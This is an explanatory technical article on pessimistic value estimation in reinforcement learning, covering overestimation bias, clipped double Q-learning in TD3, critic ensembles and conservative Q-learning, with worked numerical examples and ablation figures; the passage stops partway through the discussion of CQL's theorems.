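# Pessimistic value estimation in reinforcement learning: error correction, caution and the comparison with animal threat bias

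## Actors, critics and learning from fixed data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. A walking robot might earn a point for every metre it covers, and the algorithm looks for the behaviour that earns the most points over time. Most such algorithms estimate how good each available action is. Pessimistic value estimation is a family of techniques that deliberately set those estimates low, and lowest where there is least data. The best-known are conservative Q-learning, lower confidence bounds, and critics that take the lower of two estimates. Engineers adopted these techniques largely to correct a technical fault. Estimates based on little data are often wrong, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. The resulting behaviour can look prudent, and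 it somewhat resembles the way animals treat ambiguous things as threats.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalized as Markov decision processes, which describe the world at each time step by a state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, and the environment gives a reward *r* (a single number) and moves to a new state *s′*, possibly at random. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability for each action. The agent aims for a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 on three successive steps give a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 9.1.

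The Q-value of an action, Q(*s*, *a*), is the return that the agent can expect on average if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. Nobody hands the agent these numbers. It has to estimate them, and the standard tool is the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of whatever comes next:

Q(*s*, *a*) = average of [ *r* + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) ]

Here *a′* is the action the policy chooses in the next state, and the average is over the randomness in the environment and the policy. A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side from the current estimates and moves the left-hand side towards it.

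Suppose a warehouse robot in a corridor estimates the value of turning left at 8. It turns left, collects a reward of 2 and arrives at a loading bay, where its policy picks "unload", which has an estimated value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for turning left is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the algorithm moves each estimate halfway to its target, the estimate for turning left rises from 8 to 9.5.

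Only the 2 in that target was observed. The 10 was itself an estimate, and learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It lets the robot learn after every step without waiting for the day to end, but it also passes errors back to earlier steps. If unloading is really worth 4, then turning left is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, and the backup has moved the estimate further from the truth. An error of 6 at the loading bay becomes an error of 5.4 in the corridor and 4.86 one step before that. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error after each round of updates is at most that round's fresh error plus γ times the previous round's worst error over the possible next actions. With γ at 0.9 and a fresh error of 1 per round, the total can climb to 10.

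### The actor and the critic

An agent with only a few actions can compare their Q-values and choose the action with the highest, as the Q-learning algorithm does. A robot arm whose motors accept any torque within a range has infinitely many actions, so it can't compare them all at every step. Actor-critic methods avoid this search by learning two functions, usually neural networks. The critic estimates Q-values. The actor is the policy, and training adjusts it to favour the actions with the highest estimated Q-values in each state.

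The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the generic actor-critic algorithm as a loop. The agent acts and stores what happened in a buffer. The critic then learns from Bellman targets built on the stored records. Next, the algorithm draws states from the buffer, has the actor choose an action for each, and adjusts the actor to favour actions that the critic rates more highly. Both these actions and the next actions *a′* in the critic's targets come from the current actor, so they may not match any in the buffer.

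In this design the actor learns from the critic's ratings and never directly from reward, so training pushes it towards an action with a mistakenly high rating as strongly as towards one whose high rating is correct. Exploitation of critic errors is the policy's drift towards actions that the critic rates highly only because it is wrong about them. The errors that matter are mostly overestimation, meaning a learned value above the true one, because taking a maximum over noisy estimates favours those that happen to be too high.

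### Learning without trying

An online learner alternates between acting and updating. An offline learner trains on a fixed dataset and gets no more data until its finished policy is put into use. Levine and colleagues give medicine as an example of where this is useful. Letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be unacceptable, but hospitals have records of what physicians did and how patients fared. In this case the physicians are the behaviour policy, which means the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the data.

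Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better than the people or programs that produced its data, so it must estimate what would have happened had they acted differently. This makes it harder than copying the behaviour policy, because the dataset contains evidence for only some of these estimates. The support of a dataset is the set of state-action pairs that the data distribution can produce. In practice, researchers often use a small probability as the cutoff. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, for example, forbid the learned policy any action that the behaviour policy takes with a probability at or below some threshold. An out-of-distribution action is one that the dataset does not contain, or barely contains, in the state in question.

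Staying within the support of the data is a weaker constraint than imitating the data. Levine and colleagues give the example of a robot on a line, where the behaviour policy strongly prefers to step left although the goal is to the right. A learner that must stay close to the recorded proportions of actions still steps left too often, but one that may choose any action that appears in the data can step right every time and reach the goal.

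Unfamiliar actions cause problems during training. The critic is trained only on states from the dataset, so only the actions can be unfamiliar at that stage. Unfamiliar states come later, when the policy runs in the world and leaves the recorded paths. Levine and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a known result on imitation. Suppose a learner has the correct action for every state in its dataset and errs in those states with probability ε. Over a task of *H* steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *H*²ε, because one mistake can lead it to states it has no data about. If it can also collect correct actions for the states its own policy reaches, the number grows in proportion to *H*ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that means about one mistake instead of about 100.

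### Why the error never comes to light

Online learning corrects overestimation through experience. If the critic wrongly rates an action as excellent, the policy tries it, the reward is lower than predicted, and the estimate comes down. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that such errors can even help an online agent, because they lead it to explore places it knows little about. In offline learning, the policy never tries the action. The dataset contains no record that contradicts the estimate, and further training doesn't add one.

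Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated one-legged robot and a standard actor-critic algorithm. In the most informative of their three experiments, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same growing dataset for a million steps. The first agent generated the data by acting in the simulation, while the second only learned from it. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while the first agent's stayed steady. Both learned from the same data, so the quality of the dataset is unlikely to explain the difference. However, only the first agent's mistakes led to actions whose results were added to the dataset. In further experiments, the passive learner also did poorly with a larger, more varied dataset and with records from an expert, whose actions it soon abandoned for others that the critic had overrated.

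Kumar, Tucker and colleagues found the same thing on a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative while the critic's estimates were large and positive, and more data did not close the gap. *Offline reinforcement learning* (Kumar and Singh, 2021), an article for a general technical audience, reports estimates of around 10 billion in some cases. The problem is not limited to continuous actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) used Atari games, where the player has a short list of moves, and found that existing algorithms trained on one policy's records performed worse than that policy.

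Theory suggests that more data alone may not make offline learning reliable. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives a worst-case result for problems with *d* numerical features and *H* steps. Even if the data cover every direction in the feature space, which would be enough for ordinary prediction, some problems still require roughly (*d*/2)^*H* samples for any offline algorithm to find a good policy. This amounts to ten billion samples for 20 features and 10 steps.

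Standard algorithms sometimes work offline. Levine and colleagues mention a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts with ordinary Q-learning, although further practice still improved it considerably. They also point out that if the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, no action is out of distribution and standard methods can do very well. Problems arise when the data leave out some actions, because the maximisation can then select actions whose values are overestimated.

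### Ignorance and chance

An estimate can be uncertain because data or knowledge is lacking, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or because the world involves chance, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but nothing can settle the coin flip before the coin lands. In reinforcement learning, aleatoric uncertainty can come from the rewards, the transitions between states and the policy's own random choices (*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, 2026).

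The boundary between chance and ignorance depends somewhat on what the learner can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes of object overlap, so the best prediction is a probability, until someone measures another feature that separates them. What looked like chance was ignorance of that feature. They also report an argument, common among Bayesian statisticians, that an agent forced to decide may have no use for the distinction. The distinction matters when the agent can decline to decide, wait or gather more information. More data would remove an offline learner's ignorance, but the learner cannot collect any.

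### Three actions

For example, an agent might be in a single state with three possible actions. The episode ends after one step, so each action's Q-value is its average reward.

| Action | Records in the dataset | Learned estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400, each paying 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4, averaging 7 | 7 | 4 |
| C | none | 9 | −100 |

There is little uncertainty about A. B's reward varies, and four lucky draws have made its average 3 too high. More records would correct the average, but each individual reward would still be random. The uncertainty about C comes entirely from a lack of data. The network never trained on C, so its estimate of 9 is arbitrary and gives no evidence of C's value.

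A learner that trusts its estimates picks C. Online, it would have to take C once and lose 100 before it lowered the estimate. It would then try B, whose average would fall towards 4, and settle on A once that average dropped below 5. Offline, the learner finishes training with the policy "take C" and takes C every time it is used.

A pessimistic method might lower the poorly supported values, B to 4.5 and C to 3. The agent would then pick A and collect 5, the best available. Kumar and Singh have such outcomes in mind when they call low values for unseen actions a "safe" strategy, which keeps the policy away from those actions and makes it perform reliably.

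The lower estimates protected the agent by changing which action ranked highest. Subtracting 1,000 from all three original estimates gives −995, −993 and −991, and the agent still takes C. Lowering only C, to 6, makes the agent take B because of four lucky records, which replaces a disastrous error with a mild one. And if C had really been worth +100, the lowering that sent the agent to A would have prevented no harm and left it with 95 less.

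So behaviour should count as cautious if it lowers the probability of harm in the real environment, regardless of the critic's estimates. By that definition, the agent that moves from C to A in the original example is cautious, and the agent with 1,000 subtracted from every estimate is not. It is much harder to tell which kind of agent a pessimistic algorithm has produced when there are millions of states and the true values are unknown. Lowering poorly supported values may make an agent cautious, or it may only change which of the critic's errors its policy exploits.

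## Overestimation and taking the lower of two critics

The most common remedy for overestimation in actor-critic methods is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. It was designed for online agents, which can test their estimates but still overestimate badly.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose that a state offers ten actions, each worth exactly 0, and that the learner's estimate of each contains an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of the ten estimates is biased, since each is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of them is about 1.54 on average. With two actions it would be 0.56, and with a hundred about 2.5. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this effect in Q-learning in 1993, and researchers now call it maximisation bias. For any errors ε that average zero,

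average of [ max (Q(*s′*, *a′*) + ε) ] ≥ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

where both maxima are over the actions *a′*. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, link it to work in economics on the winner's curse: the highest bidder in an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

Maximisation bias is small when one action is far better than the others. If one action is worth 10 and nine are worth 0, the first will almost always have the highest estimate, so errors of this size add little to the maximum. The bias is largest when the actions are too close in value for the learner to tell them apart easily.

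Q-learning uses the maximum estimate in its Bellman target, so bootstrapping compounds the bias. If every state has ten actions and none ever yields a reward, every true value is zero. But suppose each backup adds fresh errors that raise the highest of the ten estimates by 1.54 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average highest estimate then settles at 1.54 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, it settles at 154.

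Collecting more data doesn't remove all of these errors. Ren and colleagues explain that neural networks learn from small batches of records, and each update can unpredictably shift the estimates for state-action pairs outside the batch. This is why researchers have seen dramatic overestimation even in environments with almost no randomness.

### An actor that climbs the critic's errors

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that updating the actor towards highly rated actions also causes overestimation, even though an actor-critic algorithm takes no explicit maximum.

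Their proof compares two versions of the actor after one small training step of equal size. The real actor follows the slope of the critic's estimates. An imaginary actor follows the slope of the true Q-values, which no algorithm knows. The critic must rate the real actor at least as highly as the imaginary one, because the real actor took the steepest path up the critic's estimates. In true value the order is reversed, because the imaginary actor took the steepest path up the true values. If the critic doesn't underrate the imaginary actor on average, these facts form a chain:

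critic's rating of the real actor ≥ critic's rating of the imaginary actor ≥ true value of the imaginary actor ≥ true value of the real actor

The critic's value estimate for the actor it has just trained is at least as high as that actor's true value. The overestimate from a single step may be tiny, but the critic's next targets use the new actor's choices, so a bad action with a high estimated value can push up the estimates that made the actor choose it.

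To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues ran DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker for a million steps. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the policy's actual returns over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

Another of their experiments shows that much of the damage comes from the actor. Most such algorithms compute Bellman targets from target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the actor and critic. When the team removed these copies on the hopper task, the value estimates for a fixed policy fluctuated more but still converged much as before. When the actor kept learning from the critic, its policy could exploit the critic's errors, and the estimates diverged wildly.

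### One critic chooses, another rates

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010. The algorithm keeps two separate sets of Q-values, picks the action with the highest value in the first set, and takes that action's value from the second. In the example with ten worthless actions, the chosen action is one that the first set overestimates by chance. If the errors in the second set are independent, its estimate for that action is 0 on average, and the bias of 1.54 disappears.

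Using one set of value estimates to choose an action and a second set to rate it can replace overestimation with a slight underestimation. When the actions differ in value, errors in the first set sometimes make an inferior action appear best. The second set then gives an unbiased estimate of that action's value, so the result tends to be slightly below the value of the best action.

In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues published Double DQN, a version of double Q-learning for neural networks. It avoids training a second critic by using the target network, a delayed copy of the current one, to evaluate the chosen action. Fujimoto and colleagues tried the equivalent in an actor-critic algorithm, and it overestimated about as much as DDPG. Because the actor changes slowly, the current critic and its delayed copy have nearly the same errors, so the copy also overestimates the value of the chosen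 action.

They then tried the original method with two actors and two critics, with each critic evaluating the other's actor. This worked better but left some overestimation. The two critics weren't independent, because they learned from the same stored experience and each used the other's estimates in its targets. In some states, the critic meant to correct an overestimate gave an even higher estimate.

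### Clipped double Q-learning step by step

Fujimoto and colleagues therefore capped one critic's rating with the other's. They called the method clipped double Q-learning and built it into an algorithm named TD3, for "twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient". After each action in the environment, TD3 does the following:

1. It draws 100 stored records, each containing a state, an action, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
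2. For each next state, the slow copy of the actor chooses an action, and the algorithm adds a little random noise to get *a′*.
3. The slow copies of the two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, both rate that action.
4. The lower rating goes into the target: *y* = *r* + γ × min( Q₁(*s′*, *a′*), Q₂(*s′*, *a′*) ).
5. Both critics move towards *y*.
6. On every second round, the actor moves towards actions that the first critic rates more highly, and the slow copies move 0.5% of the way towards their originals.

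In the warehouse example, the critic's estimate for unloading was 10 when the true value was 4, so the target for turning left was 11 instead of 5.6. If a second critic's estimate for unloading is 6, using the lower estimate gives a target of 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, which is still too high but removes two-thirds of the error.

The critics begin with different random weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes. If the second critic's rating is higher, the target is the same as with the first critic alone. If it is lower, the target falls, and Fujimoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the first critic is overestimating. The actor in TD3 is still trained to maximize the first critic's rating alone, so the minimum affects the policy only through the targets. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, uses the lower rating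 to train the actor as well.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simple version of the method, which stores Q-values in two tables, finds the optimal values if it visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Because both tables move towards the same target, every update shrinks the gap between them, and the pessimism fades. The gap in any entry therefore depends on how far apart the tables started and how much the algorithm has updated that entry. An entry that is never updated keeps its original gap, which may be large or close to zero.

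### How large the correction is

If two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and those errors didn't influence the choice of action, the lower of their estimates is on average 0.56σ below the true value. The underestimate is smaller when one critic's errors did influence the choice. In the example with ten worthless actions, if the first critic picks the action it ranks highest and the target uses the lower of the two estimates, the target averages about −0.05, compared with 0 for double Q-learning and 1.54 for ordinary Q-learning.

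Real critics are neither independent nor unbiased. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, use a more general formula. When both critics overestimate by *m* on average, both have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average error of the lower estimate is

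*m* − σ √( (1 − ρ) / π )

Suppose *m* is half of σ. If the critics' errors are uncorrelated, the two terms nearly cancel, leaving a bias of −0.06σ. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the lower estimate is still 0.32σ too high, because the critics' errors are mostly shared. Taking the lower estimate can therefore overestimate values on one task and underestimate them on another.

Saglam and colleagues measured the bias of TD3 on several simulated control tasks. The critics first overestimated the true values and later underestimated them. The underestimation kept growing on a four-legged robot called Ant but levelled off on a humanoid robot. To correct the bias, they add a third critic, whose estimate caps the higher of the other two.

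### What the ablation found

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the parts of TD3 by removing them one at a time. They also added only the minimum of the two critics to a retuned version of DDPG, and tried replacing the minimum with each of the two older double methods while keeping the rest of TD3. The table gives average returns near the end of training over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
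|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 with double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| TD3 with Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG plus the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

Without the minimum, TD3 lost 80% of its return on Ant and more than 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. It lost nothing on HalfCheetah, and adding the minimum alone to DDPG made that robot considerably slower. On Hopper, the minimum barely helped unless it was combined with the other changes. These figures are good evidence that overestimation was lowering returns on three of the four robots. But they measure reward, and don't show whether the robots fell or damaged themselves less often while learning.

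### Low estimates that sustain themselves

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates can make values too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues argue that this is far preferable to overestimation. The actor learns to choose overrated actions, and their inflated values then enter the targets of earlier states. Because it learns to avoid underrated actions, their errors don't spread through the policy update.

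Ren and colleagues found that low estimates can still persist. Their example has two states. In state 1, every action gives a reward of 1 and returns to state 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the state is worth 100. In state 0, the agent can stay and receive 1.1, or receive 1 and move to state 1. Staying forever is worth 110, so the agent should stay. The learner knows the rewards exactly, but each estimate contains a random error of up to 1 in either direction.

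Suppose the learner currently values state 0 at 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and leaving 100. The gap of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the learner picks staying only 62% of the time. Double Q-learning gives a fair value to this mixture of good and bad choices, which is again 100.16. The low estimate therefore persists, because it leads to the poor choices that make it accurate. The estimate would also remain unchanged at 101.16 and at the correct value, 110.

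A run of lucky errors can carry the learner out of a resting point, but escape is slow. Ren and colleagues ran the example a thousand times from a starting value of 100, with normally distributed errors, and nearly a third of the runs had not found the optimal solution after 200,000 iterations. They showed that clipped double Q-learning also has several resting points in a slightly different problem. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't meet the condition they used to prove that such traps exist, but they leave open whether it has any.

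This weakens the argument for preferring underestimation. The actor may avoid an underrated action, but bootstrapping still carries a state's low value into the estimate of every action that leads there, including staying put. The example is artificial, with a starting value chosen to expose the trap. Still, when Ren and colleagues added a lower limit to the targets, computed by planning over the agent's stored experience, the agent learned faster and scored higher on many Atari games.

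### Pessimistic underexploration

Avoiding underrated actions also keeps an agent from discovering that they are underrated. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call this pessimistic underexploration. They start from the fact that the lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them. Half the distance is also the standard deviation of the pair, so the minimum can be written as

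min(Q₁, Q₂) = mean − 1 × standard deviation

and read as a rough lower confidence bound, a value that the true one probably exceeds. For ratings of 10 and 6, the mean is 8, the standard deviation is 2 and the bound is 6.

A robot's policy typically has a preferred action and randomly tries others near it. If the lower bound on value has a false peak, training moves the preferred action to that peak and narrows the range of actions the robot tries around it. The robot then rarely tries the distant actions whose results would show that the peak is false. An online agent corrects its overestimates through experience, but it has no reason to go near an action whose estimate is too low.

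Ciosek and colleagues report signs of this on the Ant robot. Their algorithm still uses the lower bound to train the actor and critics, but it collects experience with a separate policy. That policy stays close to the trained one while favouring actions with a high upper bound, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The algorithm learned a humanoid task from less experience than the best earlier methods. This suggests that, at least on that task, pessimism was useful for computing targets but harmful for choosing which actions to try.

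Underestimation is less harmful in offline learning because the learner does not explore, although the learner can still miss good actions that the data cover poorly.

### Adjusting the amount of pessimism

The minimum of the two critics' ratings is their mean minus one standard deviation, but the standard deviation can be multiplied by a number other than 1. Moskovitz and colleagues (2021) proposed an algorithm, Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), that changes this multiplier during training. *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) describes TOP as switching between the plain mean of the two critics and a value somewhat below their minimum. For ratings of 10 and 6, these are 8 and about 5.2. A bandit algorithm chooses between the two settings by trying each and tracking the returns of whole episodes.

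*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticises this procedure as slow because the bandit gets only one signal per episode. In its experiments, a walker and the Ant robot did best with moderate pessimism, which the bandit failed to find. Settings that raised the next episode's return often did not make learning efficient overall. The paper's alternative method estimates the critic's current bias after every training step and adjusts the pessimism to match.

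Tasdighi and colleagues instead set the degree of pessimism separately for the actor and the critics, so the critics can be pessimistic while the actor is optimistic. The best combination in their experiments depended on the task. Always taking the minimum is therefore one possible degree of pessimism, and there is little reason to expect it to suit every task.

How much pessimism it takes to make an agent choose the worse action depends on the gap between the actions' values. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a familiar action worth 1 and an untried one worth 2. The critic overrates them by 0.01 and 0.1, and the penalties for uncertainty are 0.01 and 0.5. They conclude that the penalties reverse the order of the two actions, but the adjusted values are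 1.0 and 1.6, so the agent still chooses the better action. Penalties can reverse the order as they describe, but in this example the penalty on the untried action would have to exceed 1.1.

### Larger ensembles

Adding critics is another way to add pessimism. Taking the lowest of ten independent estimates lowers the result by 1.54 standard deviations on average, as much as taking the highest raises it. With 500 estimates, the reduction is about 3 standard deviations. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) introduced SAC-N, which applies this to offline learning by using the lowest estimate from *N* critics in SAC.

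The tests used recorded data from three simulated robots, with six datasets for each. SAC-N matched or beat the best earlier methods on all of them without any explicit rule against unfamiliar actions. It relies on the critics to disagree where data are scarce, because it lowers an unfamiliar action's value only to the extent that they disagree. Five or fewer critics were enough on some datasets, but the hopper tasks needed 200 to 500.

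SAC-N needed so many critics partly because they resembled one another, and the lowest of many similar estimates is not much lower than the rest. The same paper's second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the training objective that makes the critics more diverse. It performed slightly better than SAC-N and needed fewer than 50 critics on the hopper tasks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on SAC-N and EDAC, and notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance.

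### Replacing the minimum

If the minimum works by countering errors in the critics, a method that prevents those errors should make the minimum unnecessary. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* with 64 variants of SAC built from three groups of techniques. They ran each variant ten times on each of 14 simulated tasks, half of them movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and half manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark.

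One group contained pessimistic corrections to the critic: the minimum of two critics, TOP and the learned adjustment from *Learning Pessimism*. The other groups contained general neural network techniques unrelated to pessimism. For example, layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to keep them within a steady range, and spectral normalisation limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input. Resets periodically replace the network's weights with new random ones, and the agent then relearns from its stored experience.

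Nauman and colleagues measured overestimation as the gap between the critic's output and the policy's actual returns. Both kinds of normalisation and the resets reduced overestimation more effectively than the methods designed to reduce it. In agents that already used these general techniques, adding a pessimistic correction often worsened performance. Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates helped on the movement tasks from the Control Suite but significantly reduced performance on the manipulation tasks.

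How well the replacements work also depends on the task. Layer normalisation was essential for making a simulated dog trot and run, but it did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation worked better. TOP, a partial exception among the pessimistic methods, did well on the Control Suite. Because all the experiments used SAC with online learning, they don't show that normalisation can replace pessimism when the agent can't collect new data.

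Overestimation had the strongest correlation with poor returns on both benchmarks, apart from the dog tasks, and techniques that aren't biased toward low values reduced it best. On these tasks the agents needed more accurate critics. Pessimism, such as taking the lower of two critics' estimates, was one way to compensate for inaccurate critics, but often not the best.

The algorithm that Gao and colleagues published in 2026 still takes the minimum of two critics. It subtracts a random penalty from each critic's estimate, based on its uncertainty, and uses the lower result in its target. They describe TD3 and SAC as still prone to overestimation, while Saglam and colleagues measured underestimation in TD3. Both can be right because the direction of the bias depends on the task, the stage of training and how similar the critics' errors are.

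### What "safer" means here

Fujimoto and colleagues claim that taking the minimum also steers the policy towards states whose values the critics estimate with little variance, which leads to "safer policy updates". The mathematics is sound. If two actions are both worth 5, and the critics' independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second, the lower estimate averages 4.7 for the first and 2.7 for the second. The policy will therefore tend to choose the first.

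Taking the lower estimate makes the training process safer, because a wild estimate is less likely to make it go wrong, but variance in the critics' errors is a poor guide to danger in the world. If a robot has walked along a cliff edge ten thousand times, its two critics may agree closely about the path, so taking the minimum lowers the path's value very little, while it may greatly lower the value of a harmless meadow that the robot has never crossed.

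Another part of TD3, the small random noise added to the action in step 2, relates more closely to physical danger. It makes the critics learn the average value of an action and others close to it. If a slight deviation from the chosen action would send the robot over the edge, and falling reduces the reward, that average is lower. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this could help in unpredictable environments where failure is possible.

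The minimum has no comparable link. Suppose two critics rate action C from the earlier example, which has no records and a true value of −100. If their ratings are 9 and 8, the lower is still above the 7 for B, so the agent takes C. If they are 9 and −3, the agent avoids C and the disaster. Neither pair is based on any information about the true value, and the pairs may differ only because of the critics' random starting weights. The minimum corrects the upward bias from choosing actions by their estimated values, to the extent that the two critics' errors differ. Its formula contains a reward, a discount factor and two ratings, so it accounts for harm only if the reward already does.

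## Conservative Q-learning

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates lowers a value only where the critics disagree, and two critics can make the same mistake. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proposed conservative Q-learning (CQL), which doesn't depend on disagreement. CQL changes the critic's training to lower the values of actions the policy favours and raise the values of actions in the dataset. It soon became a standard method in offline reinforcement learning, and many researchers have since tried to make it less pessimistic.

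### The training objective

An ordinary critic learns by minimising its Bellman error, the gap between its estimate for a recorded action and the Bellman target for that action. CQL minimises

½ × average squared Bellman error + α × ( average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the dataset's actions )

All the averages are over states in the dataset. The first term in the brackets is the critic's average estimate for the actions the policy chooses in those states, and the second is its average estimate for the actions recorded in the dataset. When a policy exploits critic errors, the critic's estimates are much higher for the policy's actions than for the recorded ones, so the difference is large. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and with α at 0 the critic is an ordinary one.

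The actor still learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Earlier offline methods mostly restricted the actor instead, and many had to train a separate model of the behaviour policy to do so. CQL needs no such model, and Kumar and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic with about 20 lines of code.

The policy keeps changing during training, so the main practical version penalises whichever actions the critic currently rates highest. It replaces the first term in the brackets with a log-sum-exp:

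½ × average squared Bellman error + α × average over states of [ log Σ exp Q(*s*, *a*) − average Q of the dataset's actions in *s* ]

The sum runs over all actions. The log-sum-exp is a soft maximum, a smooth function whose value is slightly above its largest input. For the three estimates in the earlier example, 5, 7 and 9, it is 9.14. Training lowers it mostly by lowering the largest estimate. Here, 87% of the downward push falls on the action rated 9, 12% on the one rated 7 and less than 2% on the one rated 5.

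That sum has infinitely many terms when a robot's actions are continuous, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample of actions. The estimate gets noisy when the robot has many joints. A second version of CQL weights actions by the previous policy to reduce the noise. Trained on human demonstrations of a simulated hand handling a pen, the second version scored 55.8 and the first scored 37.5. But in a medium-sized maze, the second version scored 4.6 and the first scored 61.2.

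### A table with two actions

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when a table stores a separate value for every action. In a given state, let β(*a*) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action *a*, μ(*a*) the probability that the learned policy takes it, and *y*(*a*) its Bellman target. The part of the objective that involves Q(*a*) is

½ β(*a*) (Q(*a*) − *y*(*a*))² + α (μ(*a*) − β(*a*)) Q(*a*)

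At the minimum, the slope with respect to Q(*a*) is zero:

β(*a*) (Q(*a*) − *y*(*a*)) + α (μ(*a*) − β(*a*)) = 0

Dividing by β(*a*) and rearranging gives

Q(*a*) = *y*(*a*) − α ( μ(*a*) / β(*a*) − 1 )

Each update therefore shifts an action's value by −α(μ/β − 1). Suppose α is 1, one action makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and the learned policy picks the two equally often.

| | Common action | Rare action |
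|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learned policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio μ/β | 0.56 | 5 |
| Shift in value | +0.44 | −4 |

The learned policy's average value changes by 0.5 × 0.44 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.78. The behaviour policy's average doesn't change, because 0.9 × 0.44 − 0.1 × 4 = 0. The rare action's value falls so far because the Bellman error pulls each value towards its target with a strength proportional to the number of records, and the common action has nine times as many.

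CQL has raised the common action's value above its target. If the target was correct, the critic now overestimates this action. The method therefore can't promise that every estimate is too low, only that the policy's average is. In general, that average falls by α times

Σ (μ(*a*) − β(*a*))² / β(*a*)

which is never negative and is zero only when the learned policy matches the behaviour policy exactly.

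The 1.78 comes from a single update, and bootstrapping compounds it. If every state were like this one and the discount factor were 0.9, the policy's estimated value would settle 17.8 below its true value.

The shifts also change with the policy. If the learned policy switched entirely to the common action, that action's value would fall by 0.11 and the rare action's would rise by 1, which could make the policy switch back. The proof that CQL gives a lower bound while the policy is still learning (Theorem 3.3) therefore requires the policy to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues gave the actor a learning rate no higher than the critic's.

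The formula for the shift contains no reward or measure of danger. If nine out of ten recorded drivers speed up at an amber light, CQL raises the value of speeding up relative to braking because it is the more common action. Any penalty for speeding up can affect its value only through the Bellman targets.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 concerns a simpler objective that lowers the learned values of the policy's actions without raising those of the dataset's actions. If α is large enough, with high probability the learned value of every action in every recorded state is at or below its true value. The required α depends on sampling error, which is how far the rewards and transitions in the data differ from those the environment would produce on average. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a hundred times as much data allows an α one-tenth as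 large.

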